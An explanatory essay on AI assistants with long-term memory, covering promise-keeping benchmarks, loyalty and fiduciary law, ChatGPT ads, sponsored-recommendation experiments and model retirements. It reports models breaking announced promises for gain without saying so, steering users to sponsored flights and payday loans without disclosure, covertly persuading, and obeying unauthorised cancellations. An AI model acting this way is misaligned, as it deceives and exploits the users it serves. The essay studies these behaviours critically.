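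A 100,000-token conversation doesn't reproduce months of use. TriggerBench lengthens its dialogues by inserting unrelated material between the statement and the trigger, and the model reads everything in one go. Nothing rewrites or deletes the stored fact, and no user changes their mind or replaces the assistant's settings. TriggerBench therefore tests whether a model recognises the trigger and acts on it much more than whether it records and retains the fact. A product could do worse because it can also fail to record or retain the fact, or better if it keeps a compact record that spares the model from reading 100,000 tokens.

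### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) gives the model more to keep track of, with 81 scored tasks over a seven-day week divided into 80 steps. At each step, the model has to carry on with an everyday activity, such as making breakfast, and decide whether any task is due. "Take asthma medication at 21:00" depends on the clock, while "Book the appointment when a slot opens in the portal" depends on information the model sees only if it checks. Some tasks carry over to a later day, and others change or are dropped during the week. The menu of possible actions also contains decoys.

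The score has to penalise both forgetting and overeagerness. Liu and Gabriel use F1, which combines correct actions (TP), actions that weren't due (FP) and due actions that the model missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A model that completes 60 of the 81 tasks and takes 20 unnecessary actions scores 120 / (120 + 20 + 21), or about 75 per cent. With 100 unnecessary actions, it would score about 50 per cent.

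The researchers tested eight models in eight setups. The best setup let the model decide whether to receive periodic nudges to check for new information, and the average score across the models was 65.1 per cent. The paper's abstract attributes that figure to GPT-5.4, which scored 79.1 in this setup. With automatic nudges every 30 minutes, the models caught more of the tasks that needed checking, but their total false alarms rose from 178 to 489 and the average score fell to 57.8. GPT-5.2 showed the same trade-off in TriggerBench, but here it came from a change in the software around the model.

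The setups did badly on the tasks most like the loan warning. None completed more than half of the tasks that carried over to another day, or more than half of those that changed along the way. The week contains only seven cross-day tasks, so their percentages are rough. Keeping a promise from March to September is also a cross-day task, but over a much longer period, and the user may well revise the promise in between.

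Bei and colleagues designed a memory system for this problem and tested it on the same simulated week. It stores each pending intention with its goal, its condition, whether it applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages it came from. When new information arrives, a separate step determines whether the assistant should act, look for more information or wait. The system removes a one-off intention once the assistant has issued the action, or once new information shows that the user has reached the goal or given it up. If the assistant considers an action but doesn't issue it, the intention stays in memory.

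With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system scored 76 per cent, compared with 52 for the model without added memory and 73 for the best rival memory system. The share of tasks missed fell from 57 to 25 per cent, and false alarms fell from 22.5 to 10 per cent. So an assistant can forget less without becoming more overeager, and separating what it agreed to do from whether it is time to do it seems to help with both. The advantage over the best rival is small, though, and the results come from the system's own designers. In the loan example, the software would also have to decide what "another one" meant, because it records whether a request applies once or repeatedly. If it recorded the request as one-off, it would give no more warnings after the one about the car in September.

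### Promises broken for gain

All the failures so far are lapses, but a model might also remember a promise and break it to gain an advantage. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for this in six simple games. In one game, several players share a lake, and each announces how many fish it will catch, from none to five, then privately chooses its real catch. More fish means a higher payoff, but the lake collapses if the total is too high. Across the games, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. In most of those cases, they did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

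The figure is weak evidence about promises to users. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but a model may well give less weight to a promise it didn't choose. Each game also lasted a single round, without the penalties for deviating or the later dealings with other players that give people a reason to keep their word. And the researchers counted any change from the announcement as a deviation, including changes that left the whole group better off.

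With the loan warning, the assistant has no points to win and the user is not a rival player. But the experiment shows that an earlier statement in the context window doesn't by itself determine what a model does next if its instructions reward something else. A developer that earned a fee from the car lender could create such a situation, and the games don't show how an assistant would then behave.

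### Who can release the assistant from a promise

A commitment can end without the assistant having kept or broken it. If the user writes in June, "I've paid everything off, you can stop watching for loans," the assistant no longer needs to give the warning. Giving it anyway in September would be a mistake, though a milder one than forgetting a promise that still applies.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied who can release an assistant from a commitment in a harder setting, a workplace chat where a team shares one assistant. Alice asks it to book a room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Later somebody says not to bother. Under the rule the researchers adopt from philosophy and earlier work on software agents, only Alice or someone authorised by her or by company policy can release the assistant, and being her manager isn't enough. If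 a colleague says Alice has changed her mind, the assistant should treat that as evidence and check with her.

They ran scripted versions of this with six models and found two opposite errors. Some smaller models accepted Alice's cancellation and then booked the room anyway, as Qwen3.5-9B did in 69 per cent of runs. Larger models remembered the cancellation but also accepted cancellations from people with no authority to make them. When such a colleague told them directly to drop the booking, Qwen3.8-27B complied in 89 per cent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent. These figures come from runs without a stated policy on who may cancel.

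Different information reduced the two errors. Stating the rule, or recording whom the assistant owed the promise to, made most models less willing to obey the wrong person. But recording only whom the promise was owed to made three models more likely to act on a cancelled promise. The record still listed an open promise to Alice after she had cancelled it, and the assistant acted on that record. Recording whether the promise was open, released or done made the assistant much less likely to act after a cancellation. When models kept such a ledger themselves and also had a written policy, one model, GPT-6 Luna, handled 83 per cent of cases correctly, up from 49 per cent with the policy alone. Without the policy, the ledgers filled up with cancellations by people who had no right to make them.

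In a private account, the user is normally both the person the assistant made the promise to and the only one talking to it, so the dispute over authority arises mainly when people share an account. A partner who writes "she doesn't need the loan warnings any more" is in the colleague's position. The problem of status affects every user. Like the list that misled the models, a memory entry that says "warn before any new borrowing" doesn't show whether the promise is still in force. The assistant has to update that entry when it receives the June message.

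Losing the record of a promise does not release the assistant from it. If memory synthesis drops the entry in July, the assistant still owes the warning but can no longer give it. The case is harder when a user clears the assistant's memory for privacy, since they may not remember that a promise was stored there. A product could list open commitments before deleting them. If the user says in September, "Forget what I told you in March, I want this car," they have cancelled the promise, as they have the authority to do. Whether an assistant should ever hold people to earlier wishes that they now reject is a separate question about loyalty. Here it could mention the March request once, which is all it promised to do.

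### What one turn shows and what has to wait

A promise leaves evidence in several places, and no single transcript contains all of it.

| Question | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Could the assistant keep the promise? | The March reply and a description of the assistant's tools and runtime |
| Did the software record it? | A tool call in March, or the memory page soon afterwards |
| Did the record survive? | The memory page in September, as far as it shows everything |
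| Was the promise still in force? | All the sessions in between |
| Did the assistant keep it? | The September session, read together with the March one |
| Does it also warn when it shouldn't? | Other sessions that touch on money |

Tang and colleagues can answer the first two questions from a single turn, and a developer can test them thousands of times in a day before releasing a product. A good result is necessary but doesn't show that the assistant keeps its promises, because an anchored commitment can still fail at any later step. In the team chats, where every promise could be kept and episodes lasted at most 29 steps, GPT-6 Luna failed to carry out 36 per cent of the promises that nobody had cancelled. One badly specified task caused some of these failures, but the study's conclusions held without it.

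To measure the rest, someone would have to get an assistant to make conditional promises, wait, and then bring about the conditions. The score should be the number of promises kept divided by the number that came due while still in force. If 100 users ask for a warning when they consider another loan, and only 40 of them consider one, the other 60 promises never come due, and counting them as kept would make the score too high.

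The test would also need accounts whose users never made the March request, because a cautious assistant may warn anyone who asks about car finance. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it warns 70 of 100 users who asked for a warning and 40 of 100 who didn't. The promise then accounts for only 30 percentage points of the 70% warning rate. Warnings the assistant would have given anyway are just as useful to users, but they are no evidence that it would keep a less ordinary promise, such as pointing out whenever a user agrees to work on a Sunday.

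None of these experiments followed promises over months in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, but a user can run a small test in one account. If the assistant agreed to warn the user about loans, the user can open a new session and mention a tempting one while asking about something else. This is a better test than asking "What did you agree to warn me about?", which tests retrospective memory. GPT-4o passed that kind of test almost every time but missed most of the reminders in the longest conversations. Unless the user deletes the test chat and any memory made from it, the assistant may later remember a loan that doesn't exist.

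## What loyalty to a user would require, and how to test it

Loyalty means serving the user's interests, within ethical limits, when someone else would gain from the assistant doing otherwise. An assistant could keep every promise it makes and still be disloyal by steering its user towards whatever earns its provider money. Suggesting a good soup recipe is useful, but it doesn't show loyalty if nobody would profit from a bad one.

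Suppose a user started saving $300 a month in January. In June, the user asks for help applying for a shop's two-year credit plan, which charges 24 per cent a year, to buy a $1,500 sofa. The assistant's provider earns a fee from the lender. An obedient assistant fills in the form. An agreeable one tells the user that the sofa is well deserved. One designed to retain customers gives whichever answer is most likely to bring the user back. A loyal assistant mentions that the credit will cost about $400 in interest and that the savings would cover the price, and leaves the decision to the user.

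These behaviours often coincide, because people tend to like good advice and return for more. That is partly why companies can treat return visits as a sign of good service. The behaviours differ when the best advice is unwelcome or sends the user elsewhere, for example to a free debt charity.

### Advisers who must put the client first

In law, a fiduciary is an adviser who must put the client's interests first. Doctors, solicitors and trustees are the usual examples. Their clients hand over money or secrets and can't easily check the work, so the law restricts what a fiduciary may gain from the position. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand it over, although the child could not have got it any other way.

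American law professors Richards and Hartzog want to extend this kind of duty to companies that hold personal data. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2020), they propose a "no conflict" rule to stop technology companies from using people's data and online experiences against them. In a longer law review article with the same title (2022), they argue that loyalty should mean acting in people's best interests rather than obeying them. They limit the duty to what people have exposed to the company, so a firm that knows only someone's shoe size would owe them less than one that holds two years of their conversations.

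Critics call duties of loyalty unnecessary, unworkable, too individualistic and too vague to enforce. Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, respond to the charge of vagueness by supplementing the general duty with specific rules in five areas: collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation. For an assistant, a rule on personalisation could limit what the provider does with a memory, and a rule on influencing could limit how strongly the assistant may try to persuade the user. It would still be hard to define the "best interests" of someone choosing between buying a sofa and meeting a savings target, but a ban on undisclosed fees for recommending credit would be fairly easy to apply.

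Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, apply the idea to assistants themselves. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and puts users' interests first. They also want users or auditors to be able to inspect the system's goals, and users to be able to adjust how it trades off price, speed and privacy. They argue that AI loyalty could be stronger than a human fiduciary's because software presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But the main conflict, between the user's interests and those of the company that trains and instructs the software, would remain.

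They think disclosure would not be enough, because companies would either bury the notices in terms of use that nobody reads or show them so often that people dismissed them. They prefer to change how the provider earns money. With a subscription, or a phone whose price includes the assistant, the provider earns the same amount whichever option the assistant recommends. In the sofa example, that would remove the lender's fee. The provider would still gain from keeping subscribers, so it would still have a reason to make the assistant flatter them.

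*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) starts from what makes a relationship appropriate. It uses benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care, which it takes as values typical of good human relationships, to identify where relationships with assistants could go wrong. This approach covers harms that a rule about conflicts of interest might miss. For example, an assistant that charges a flat fee earns no commission by keeping a user company every evening, but it can still be bad for the user if it replaces time with friends. The paper also lists the risk that people come to depend on an assistant whose developer has made no adequate commitment to their needs. The fiduciary model gives clearer guidance when money is at stake, because it specifies whose interest comes first.

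### What months of memory add

A salesperson offering credit on a sofa knows what the customer mentions that afternoon. A provider with six months of history may know that the user gets paid on the 28th and has twice bought furniture after quarrelling with a partner, regretting it both times. A loyal adviser could use this history to suggest waiting a week, but a disloyal one could use it to decide what to offer, how to word the offer and which evening to make it.

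The moment of decision has the most obvious commercial value. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, explains in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* why the company sells advertising: "When people are close to a decision, relevant options have real value". She adds that the options must be clearly labelled and useful. An assistant with memory can tell that a decision is coming before the user asks about it, for instance because the user's lease ends in August.

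Aguirre and colleagues describe a virtuous circle in which people who trust a loyal assistant tell it more, which lets it serve them better. A disloyal provider would profit from the same disclosures, and the user would have trouble noticing, because an offer made when they are vulnerable looks much like a helpful, well-timed one.

### Whether memories may help select advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that the ad business reached a pace of $1 billion a year in September. The ads are labeled and appear on the Free and Go plans, mostly below the answer.

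OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to choose ads if a user has both memory and personalised ads turned on. Users can turn off this use of memory and past chats, or turn off all personalisation. Either way, they will still see ads based on the current chat. Advertisers don't receive chats or memories. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. In August, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a stricter arrangement in which users had to opt in and memory wasn't yet used, so the rules seem to vary by place or date.

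OpenAI also says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence its answers. If so, the sofa user could get an entirely loyal answer with an ad for store credit underneath it. The provider could still breach a "no conflict" rule by using the memory of past regrets to pick that ad. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics and gives health, mental health and politics as examples. Its examples don't include money trouble, and some financial advertisers can qualify to appear.

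The wording of an ad can also change with the user. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements* reports that on 30 October 2026, OpenAI turned on "creative enhancements" for advertisers who hadn't opted out. OpenAI may rewrite these advertisers' headlines and descriptions to suit the conversation or the user's interests, sometimes in real time, and the advertiser doesn't have to approve each version.

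Product recommendations inside the answer are closer to advice. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists memory among the things that shape them, along with price, reviews and other data, and says that product results are not ads. It also used to say that they were selected independently and not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reports that OpenAI removed that statement in November 2026. The cynical reading, as AdExchanger puts it, is that partnerships may now affect what ChatGPT recommends. The deletion doesn't show that they do, but users have lost a written assurance they could have held the company to.

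In December, OpenAI extended dots, an always-on assistant that makes suggestions unprompted and can buy things once the user approves, to all ChatGPT Plus accounts. A spokesperson told Digiday that OpenAI doesn't use the notes a dot keeps about its user to target ads, but the company has not ruled out placing ads in dots later (*OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*).

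| Product | Can memory shape what the user sees? | What the company says about payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ads in ChatGPT | Yes, if memory and ad personalisation are on | Advertisers pay, but ads don't influence answers |
| Product results in ChatGPT | Yes | These are not ads; the assurance about partnerships is gone |
| Dots | Yes | No ad placements so far |
| Ads in Microsoft's consumer Copilot | Yes, unless the user turns this off | Advertisers pay |

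These are the companies' own accounts. A user can check the settings and the labels but cannot confirm that the systems behind them are separate.

### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

Several experiments have tested what models do when asked to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to prioritise those airlines but didn't require it. Each user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

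Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28. When a user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, many models still brought up the sponsored one. Their replies contained no detectable lies about either flight, but about 65 per cent of those that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship.

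The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1 per cent on average) than to those who seemed poor (48.6 per cent). This gives poorer users some protection, although neither group gained anything from paying double. It also shows that models can change how much they favour a sponsor based on a user's personal details, and a memory profile contains many more of those than a single flight request. Telling the models to serve only the customer helped in many cases, but even then GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight over 90 per cent of the time.

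*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0 per cent. In another test, the instructions told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. Users in distress are the people a loyal adviser would most want to keep away from such loans. The OpenAI models promoted a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. In Wu and colleagues' version of the test, the newer GPT-5.1 did so 71 per cent of the time.

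Users have one easy defence, which is to ask for a neutral comparison table first. When they did, the rate of sponsored flight recommendations fell to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. This works for a choice between two flights with known prices, but a user who never learns that a cheaper option exists can't ask for it to be included.

The replication also shows how easily a mistake in the test setup can distort such figures. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave the judging model too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned blank verdicts. They had expected a sponsored recommendation rate of around 65 per cent but got 4.7 per cent, which wrongly suggested that the models almost never favoured sponsors.

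Those studies measured what models recommend, and people may ignore a recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied 2,012 people as they each chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

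| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first made no significant difference to the share of people who chose them. Telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled that share compared with search. Labelling the sponsored books reduced it slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant, which supports Aguirre and colleagues' doubts about disclosure. The harm to participants was less clear. People in the persuasion groups were about as likely as the others to keep their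 book when offered a dollar instead. After they learned which books were sponsored, about 5 per cent more of them switched to the dollar. The sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, but a promoted high-interest loan would be worse than the alternatives.

The chatbot in this study was explicitly told to persuade, so the result shows what such a system can do if its owner wants it to. Wu and colleagues' result is better evidence of what models do when nudged. Neither study gave the assistant a history with the user or tested a commercial product as companies run it.

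### January's request and June's wish

A user's earlier and later wishes can also conflict. In January the saver tells the assistant, "I'm putting away $300 a month for a deposit on a flat. Hold me to it, even if I argue." By June the account holds $1,500, and the saver writes, "Forget the plan, I'm spending it on the sofa. Help me order it."

The assistant can't tell from this message whether the user's life has changed or they have had a bad day. It has three main options.

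| Response in June | If circumstances have changed | If it is a passing impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Order the sofa at once | The user gets what they need | The savings go, and the January request did nothing |
| Refuse, because of January | The assistant blocks a sound decision | The plan may survive, if the user doesn't order the sofa elsewhere |
| Remind the user once, then help | The user explains or repeats the request, at the cost of one message | The user has a chance to reconsider |

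Following the present wish respects the user's authority over their own money, and in most matters that is reason enough to do it. Users don't want an assistant to argue about dinner because of something they wrote months earlier. But in January this user predicted the June message and asked the assistant not to give in to it. Treating that message like any other request would ignore the only instruction the user gave about how to handle it.

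Refusing takes that instruction literally. The best-known precedent is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Unlike Ulysses, the January user didn't know which danger was coming or when it would pass. The plan could be wrong by June because the flat has fallen through or a parent is ill. Refusing also doesn't prevent the purchase, since the user can order the sofa on the shop's website. Someone who needs a real barrier would do better with a savings account that charges for early withdrawal, because its terms are fixed in advance and the bank has to honour them.

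The best default is for the assistant to remind the user and then let them decide. It could say, "In January you asked me to hold you to saving for a deposit, and this would use all $1,500. Has something changed, or do you want to wait until tomorrow?" If the user still wants the sofa, the assistant helps. This is less than the user asked for with "hold me to it," and a user who always dismisses reminders could fairly complain. To address that, the assistant can agree with the user in January on something more specific, such as a day's delay before it helps spend the savings, and on how the user can cancel it.

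Like the loan warning, the reminder works only if the software has kept the January request intact. It can also be affected by the provider's interest, since a provider that earns a fee on the sofa gains if the assistant leaves the reminder out, and one that earns a fee on the savings account gains if the assistant repeats it until the user gives up.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that a loyal system should ideally learn a user's values from revealed preferences, meaning what the user chooses. The example of the saver shows that choices alone aren't enough. Five monthly deposits reveal a preference for saving, and one sofa order would reveal a preference for buying the sofa, but the record doesn't show which preference the user would stand by on reflection.

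### A proposed paired test

A bias that appears only when money is at stake couldn't have shown up in the 40 good answers from the earlier hotel example. To find such a bias, a researcher has to create the conflict deliberately. The following design is a proposal that none of the studies above used.

The test keeps one question fixed, such as "Should I buy this sofa on the shop's credit plan or save up for it?", and varies the provider's incentive and the assistant's memory. The provider earns either a fee from the credit plan or nothing. The memory contains either a relevant weakness (the user takes on credit when stressed and regrets it) or a neutral fact of the same length. For each of the four combinations, the researcher generates 200 answers and counts how many recommend the credit plan. The results below are invented.

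| | Neutral memory | Remembered weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider earns nothing | 20% | 10% |
| Provider earns a fee | 32% | 40% |
| Change caused by the fee | +12 points | +30 points |

In the row without a fee, remembering the weakness makes the assistant recommend credit less often, which is good personalisation. The last row measures disloyalty. With a neutral memory, the fee shifts the advice by 12 points, and a loyal assistant's figure would be close to zero. With the remembered weakness it shifts the advice by 30. The difference between the two shows how much further the assistant bends for a user it knows to be vulnerable:

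D = (0.40 − 0.10) − (0.32 − 0.20) = 0.18

The margin of error for D, calculated as in the earlier example but with four groups, is about 12 points. The true value therefore probably lies between 6 and 30 points, which is enough to show that exploitation occurs but not how much. If D were zero but the fee still moved the assistant's advice by 12 points in both columns, the assistant would still be disloyal, but equally so to everyone.

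Wu and colleagues came closest to this by varying both the commission (1, 10 or 20 per cent) and the user's wealth. The models generally responded more consistently to the cost to the user than to the size of the commission. But every version included a sponsor, and the information about the user's wealth came from the request itself. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma that varied who a shopping agent worked for, which is close to the other half of the design.

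Counting recommendations would miss subtler steering, so raters who don't know which version they are reading should also record whether the answer gives the total interest, mentions the savings and discloses the fee. An assistant can also influence a choice through its questions, for instance by asking which colour the user wants before asking what they can afford.

The largest gap in the design is that it can miss a bias the model learned in training. A researcher can remove a fee stated in the company's instructions and compare the answers, but if training has already taught the model to favour credit, the bias will appear in both rows and cancel out. To detect it, someone independent must judge which option is better for the user before anyone sees the answers. Outsiders also can't switch a company's commercial arrangements on and off, so a test of a real product would need the developer's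 cooperation or an auditor with access. The test should simulate the vulnerable users, because nobody should steer people with real debts towards a loan to see whether they take it.

### Whether a product can be loyal

Some people will object that loyalty is an attitude. A loyal friend cares about someone and makes sacrifices to stand by them, while a program sacrifices nothing and, as far as anyone knows, cares about nothing. On this view, calling an assistant loyal is a mistake, and perhaps a harmful one, because it encourages users to feel affection that the product can't return.

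The objection is a good reason to keep the word out of advertising. It doesn't affect the test, which measures whether a fee changes the advice, or the legal duties, which fall on companies and the people who run them. The court in *Keech v Sandford* looked at who held the lease and didn't need to find out whether the trustee was fond of the child. A regulator could ask whether a provider took a fee, disclosed it, or used a memory to time an offer, without settling what goes on inside the model.

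Loyal conduct without a caring attitude gives a user less assurance. People expect a friend who cares about them to do the right thing in situations neither of them foresaw. Evidence about an assistant's conduct covers the situations someone has tested and others reasonably like them, and the provider can change that conduct overnight with a new instruction. Institutional duties therefore matter more for assistants than for friends, because they would still apply after the instruction changed.

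### Interests of other people

A loyal assistant should not do everything that would benefit its user. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user accidentally arranges dinner with a visiting secretary-general on the same night as his twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane, which also delays every other passenger.

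Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, and a decent user would not want the plane delayed. They admit that this fails when the user isn't decent, so they also suggest giving other people's interests a minimum weight and setting hard ethical limits. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues count an assistant as misaligned if it unduly favours its user over society, or if it favours its developer over the user.

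Human fiduciaries already work within such limits. A lawyer must put the client first but may not help the client forge a document. A user's right to loyalty protects them from people who would profit from betraying them, such as the lender paying for recommendations, but it doesn't entitle them to help with cheating others. If the saver asks for help inventing a salary for the credit application, the assistant should decline, even though helping would give the user what they want now and earn its provider the fee.

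## What happens when the memory, the model or the provider changes

Between the user's request for a loan warning in March and the question about car finance in September, the provider may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or change what the memory stores. The user will probably see the same app under the same name and assume the assistant is the same too.

### The parts of one assistant

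"My assistant" can refer to five things at once: the model's weights, the stored memories, the instructions (including any persona, the character and manner the assistant keeps up), the product name and the company. The first three are θ, M and I in the earlier formula for the model's answer. The product name and the company aren't in the formula, but the company controls everything in it.

| If only this changes | What survives | What the user may lose |
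|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | The model's abilities, manner and rules | Facts about the user, standing requests, promises |
| Weights | Notes, old chats, instructions | The old model's judgement, style and way of using the notes |
| Instructions and persona | Notes, old chats, the model's abilities | A familiar character, or subjects it used to discuss |
| Product name | Everything the model works from | The ability to recognise it |
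| Company | Possibly all of the above | The old privacy terms, and the people who answered for the product |

A new model can act differently on the same saved notes. In Zhang and colleagues' reminder tests, GPT-4o missed most of the reminders that were due when the message also contained another request, while GPT-5.2 gave nearly all of them but often added unnecessary ones. OpenAI has moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 series. If the models behave in ChatGPT as they did in the tests, the same note could have led to too few reminders before the move and too many after it.

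### A promise that another model made

Suppose model A answered a user in March and saved a note: "On 12 March the assistant agreed to warn the user before any new borrowing." In July the company retires A, and model B takes over the account. When the user asks about car finance in September, B reads the note and finds a promise it did not make.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that conversations begun with the retired models now default to versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. A user can therefore reopen an old chat and get the next reply from a model that wrote none of the earlier ones.

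B could read the note as a fact about the past and do nothing. A better entry would be "Warn the user before any new borrowing (requested 12 March, still open)", because it states what any model reading it should do. To be accurate, B should also say "Your notes show that you asked in March for a warning before any new loan" rather than "I remember promising you that." Even if A were still running, it would have learned of the promise only by reading the note.

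### Replika in February 2023

Replika is a companion app made by Luka. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere. Companions that used to join in now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

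Many Replika users felt that they had lost someone after an update in early 2023, although the app and the company had stayed the same. For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 in total (0.13 per cent of posts) before the update to 63 (0.65 per cent) after it. The swing towards negative posts was much larger than in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update.

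These figures don't show what share of users suffered, because upset people had more reason to post. The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had classed as sad. Sixty-five openly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion.

To test for cause and effect, they asked 320 companion app users, recruited through the paid survey site Prolific, to imagine an update. The table shows how much the users expected to mourn, on a scale of 100.

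| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |

The option to return helped after a bad change, but it slightly raised expected mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. In another experiment with 302 users, even an improvement in the companion's language skills raised expected mourning a little, from 14 to 21. De Freitas and colleagues attribute these results to identity continuity, the sense that a companion's persona stays consistent. The experiments support that explanation, but the participants were predicting their feelings about an invented event.

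The study's figures on attachment come from more committed users. The 101 volunteers recruited through Replika forums rated their Replika as closer than a close friend but less close than a family member. Another 120, recruited through official channels with help from Replika's chief executive, expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app or car but less than a pet.

### The closure of Soulmate

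Soulmate, another companion app, closed later in 2023. Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown for *Deletion, departure, death*. Most described the loss as a death, some literally and some metaphorically. Most also coped by saving their companion's persona so they could recreate it on another service.

When the app closed, users who thought the persona was portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved for it as permanently gone, according to the summary of the study in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). The Syracuse University iSchool notes that a few of those surveyed were merely disappointed. The study covered 58 people who were willing to write about the closure, so it shows a range of reactions but not how common each one is.

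### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

With GPT-4o, the company, the product and the users' chats all survived, and OpenAI replaced the model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most users lose GPT-4o |
| Within days | OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying subscribers after protests |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement |
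| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT use |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lose it in their custom GPTs |

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT spanned 641 days, including the gap in August 2025, and that it was the default for 451 of them. OpenAI updated the model during that time, so the name covered more than one version. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

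Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent expressed reliance on it for work or other tasks. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user, keeping the chats and the ChatGPT name was not enough to preserve Rui, whereas many Soulmate users thought a persona could survive the loss of both the app and the company.

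Wu's study is larger. It used a language model to sort 61,846 original posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The study found that people valued the relationship and their settled ways of working, and often disputed that the newer models were adequate replacements. Both studies selected posts by a hashtag that calls for keeping the model, so neither shows what most ChatGPT users thought.

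When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement of GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which suggests that few minded losing it. However, only paying subscribers could choose a model, as Thurrott points out in *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If OpenAI counted all its users, and if one in twenty of them paid (a figure invented for illustration), then 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day.

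*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to rebuild what they had lost. They could use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Wu found that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew the version matching ChatGPT's, and that the newest fixed copy still available dates from November 2024.

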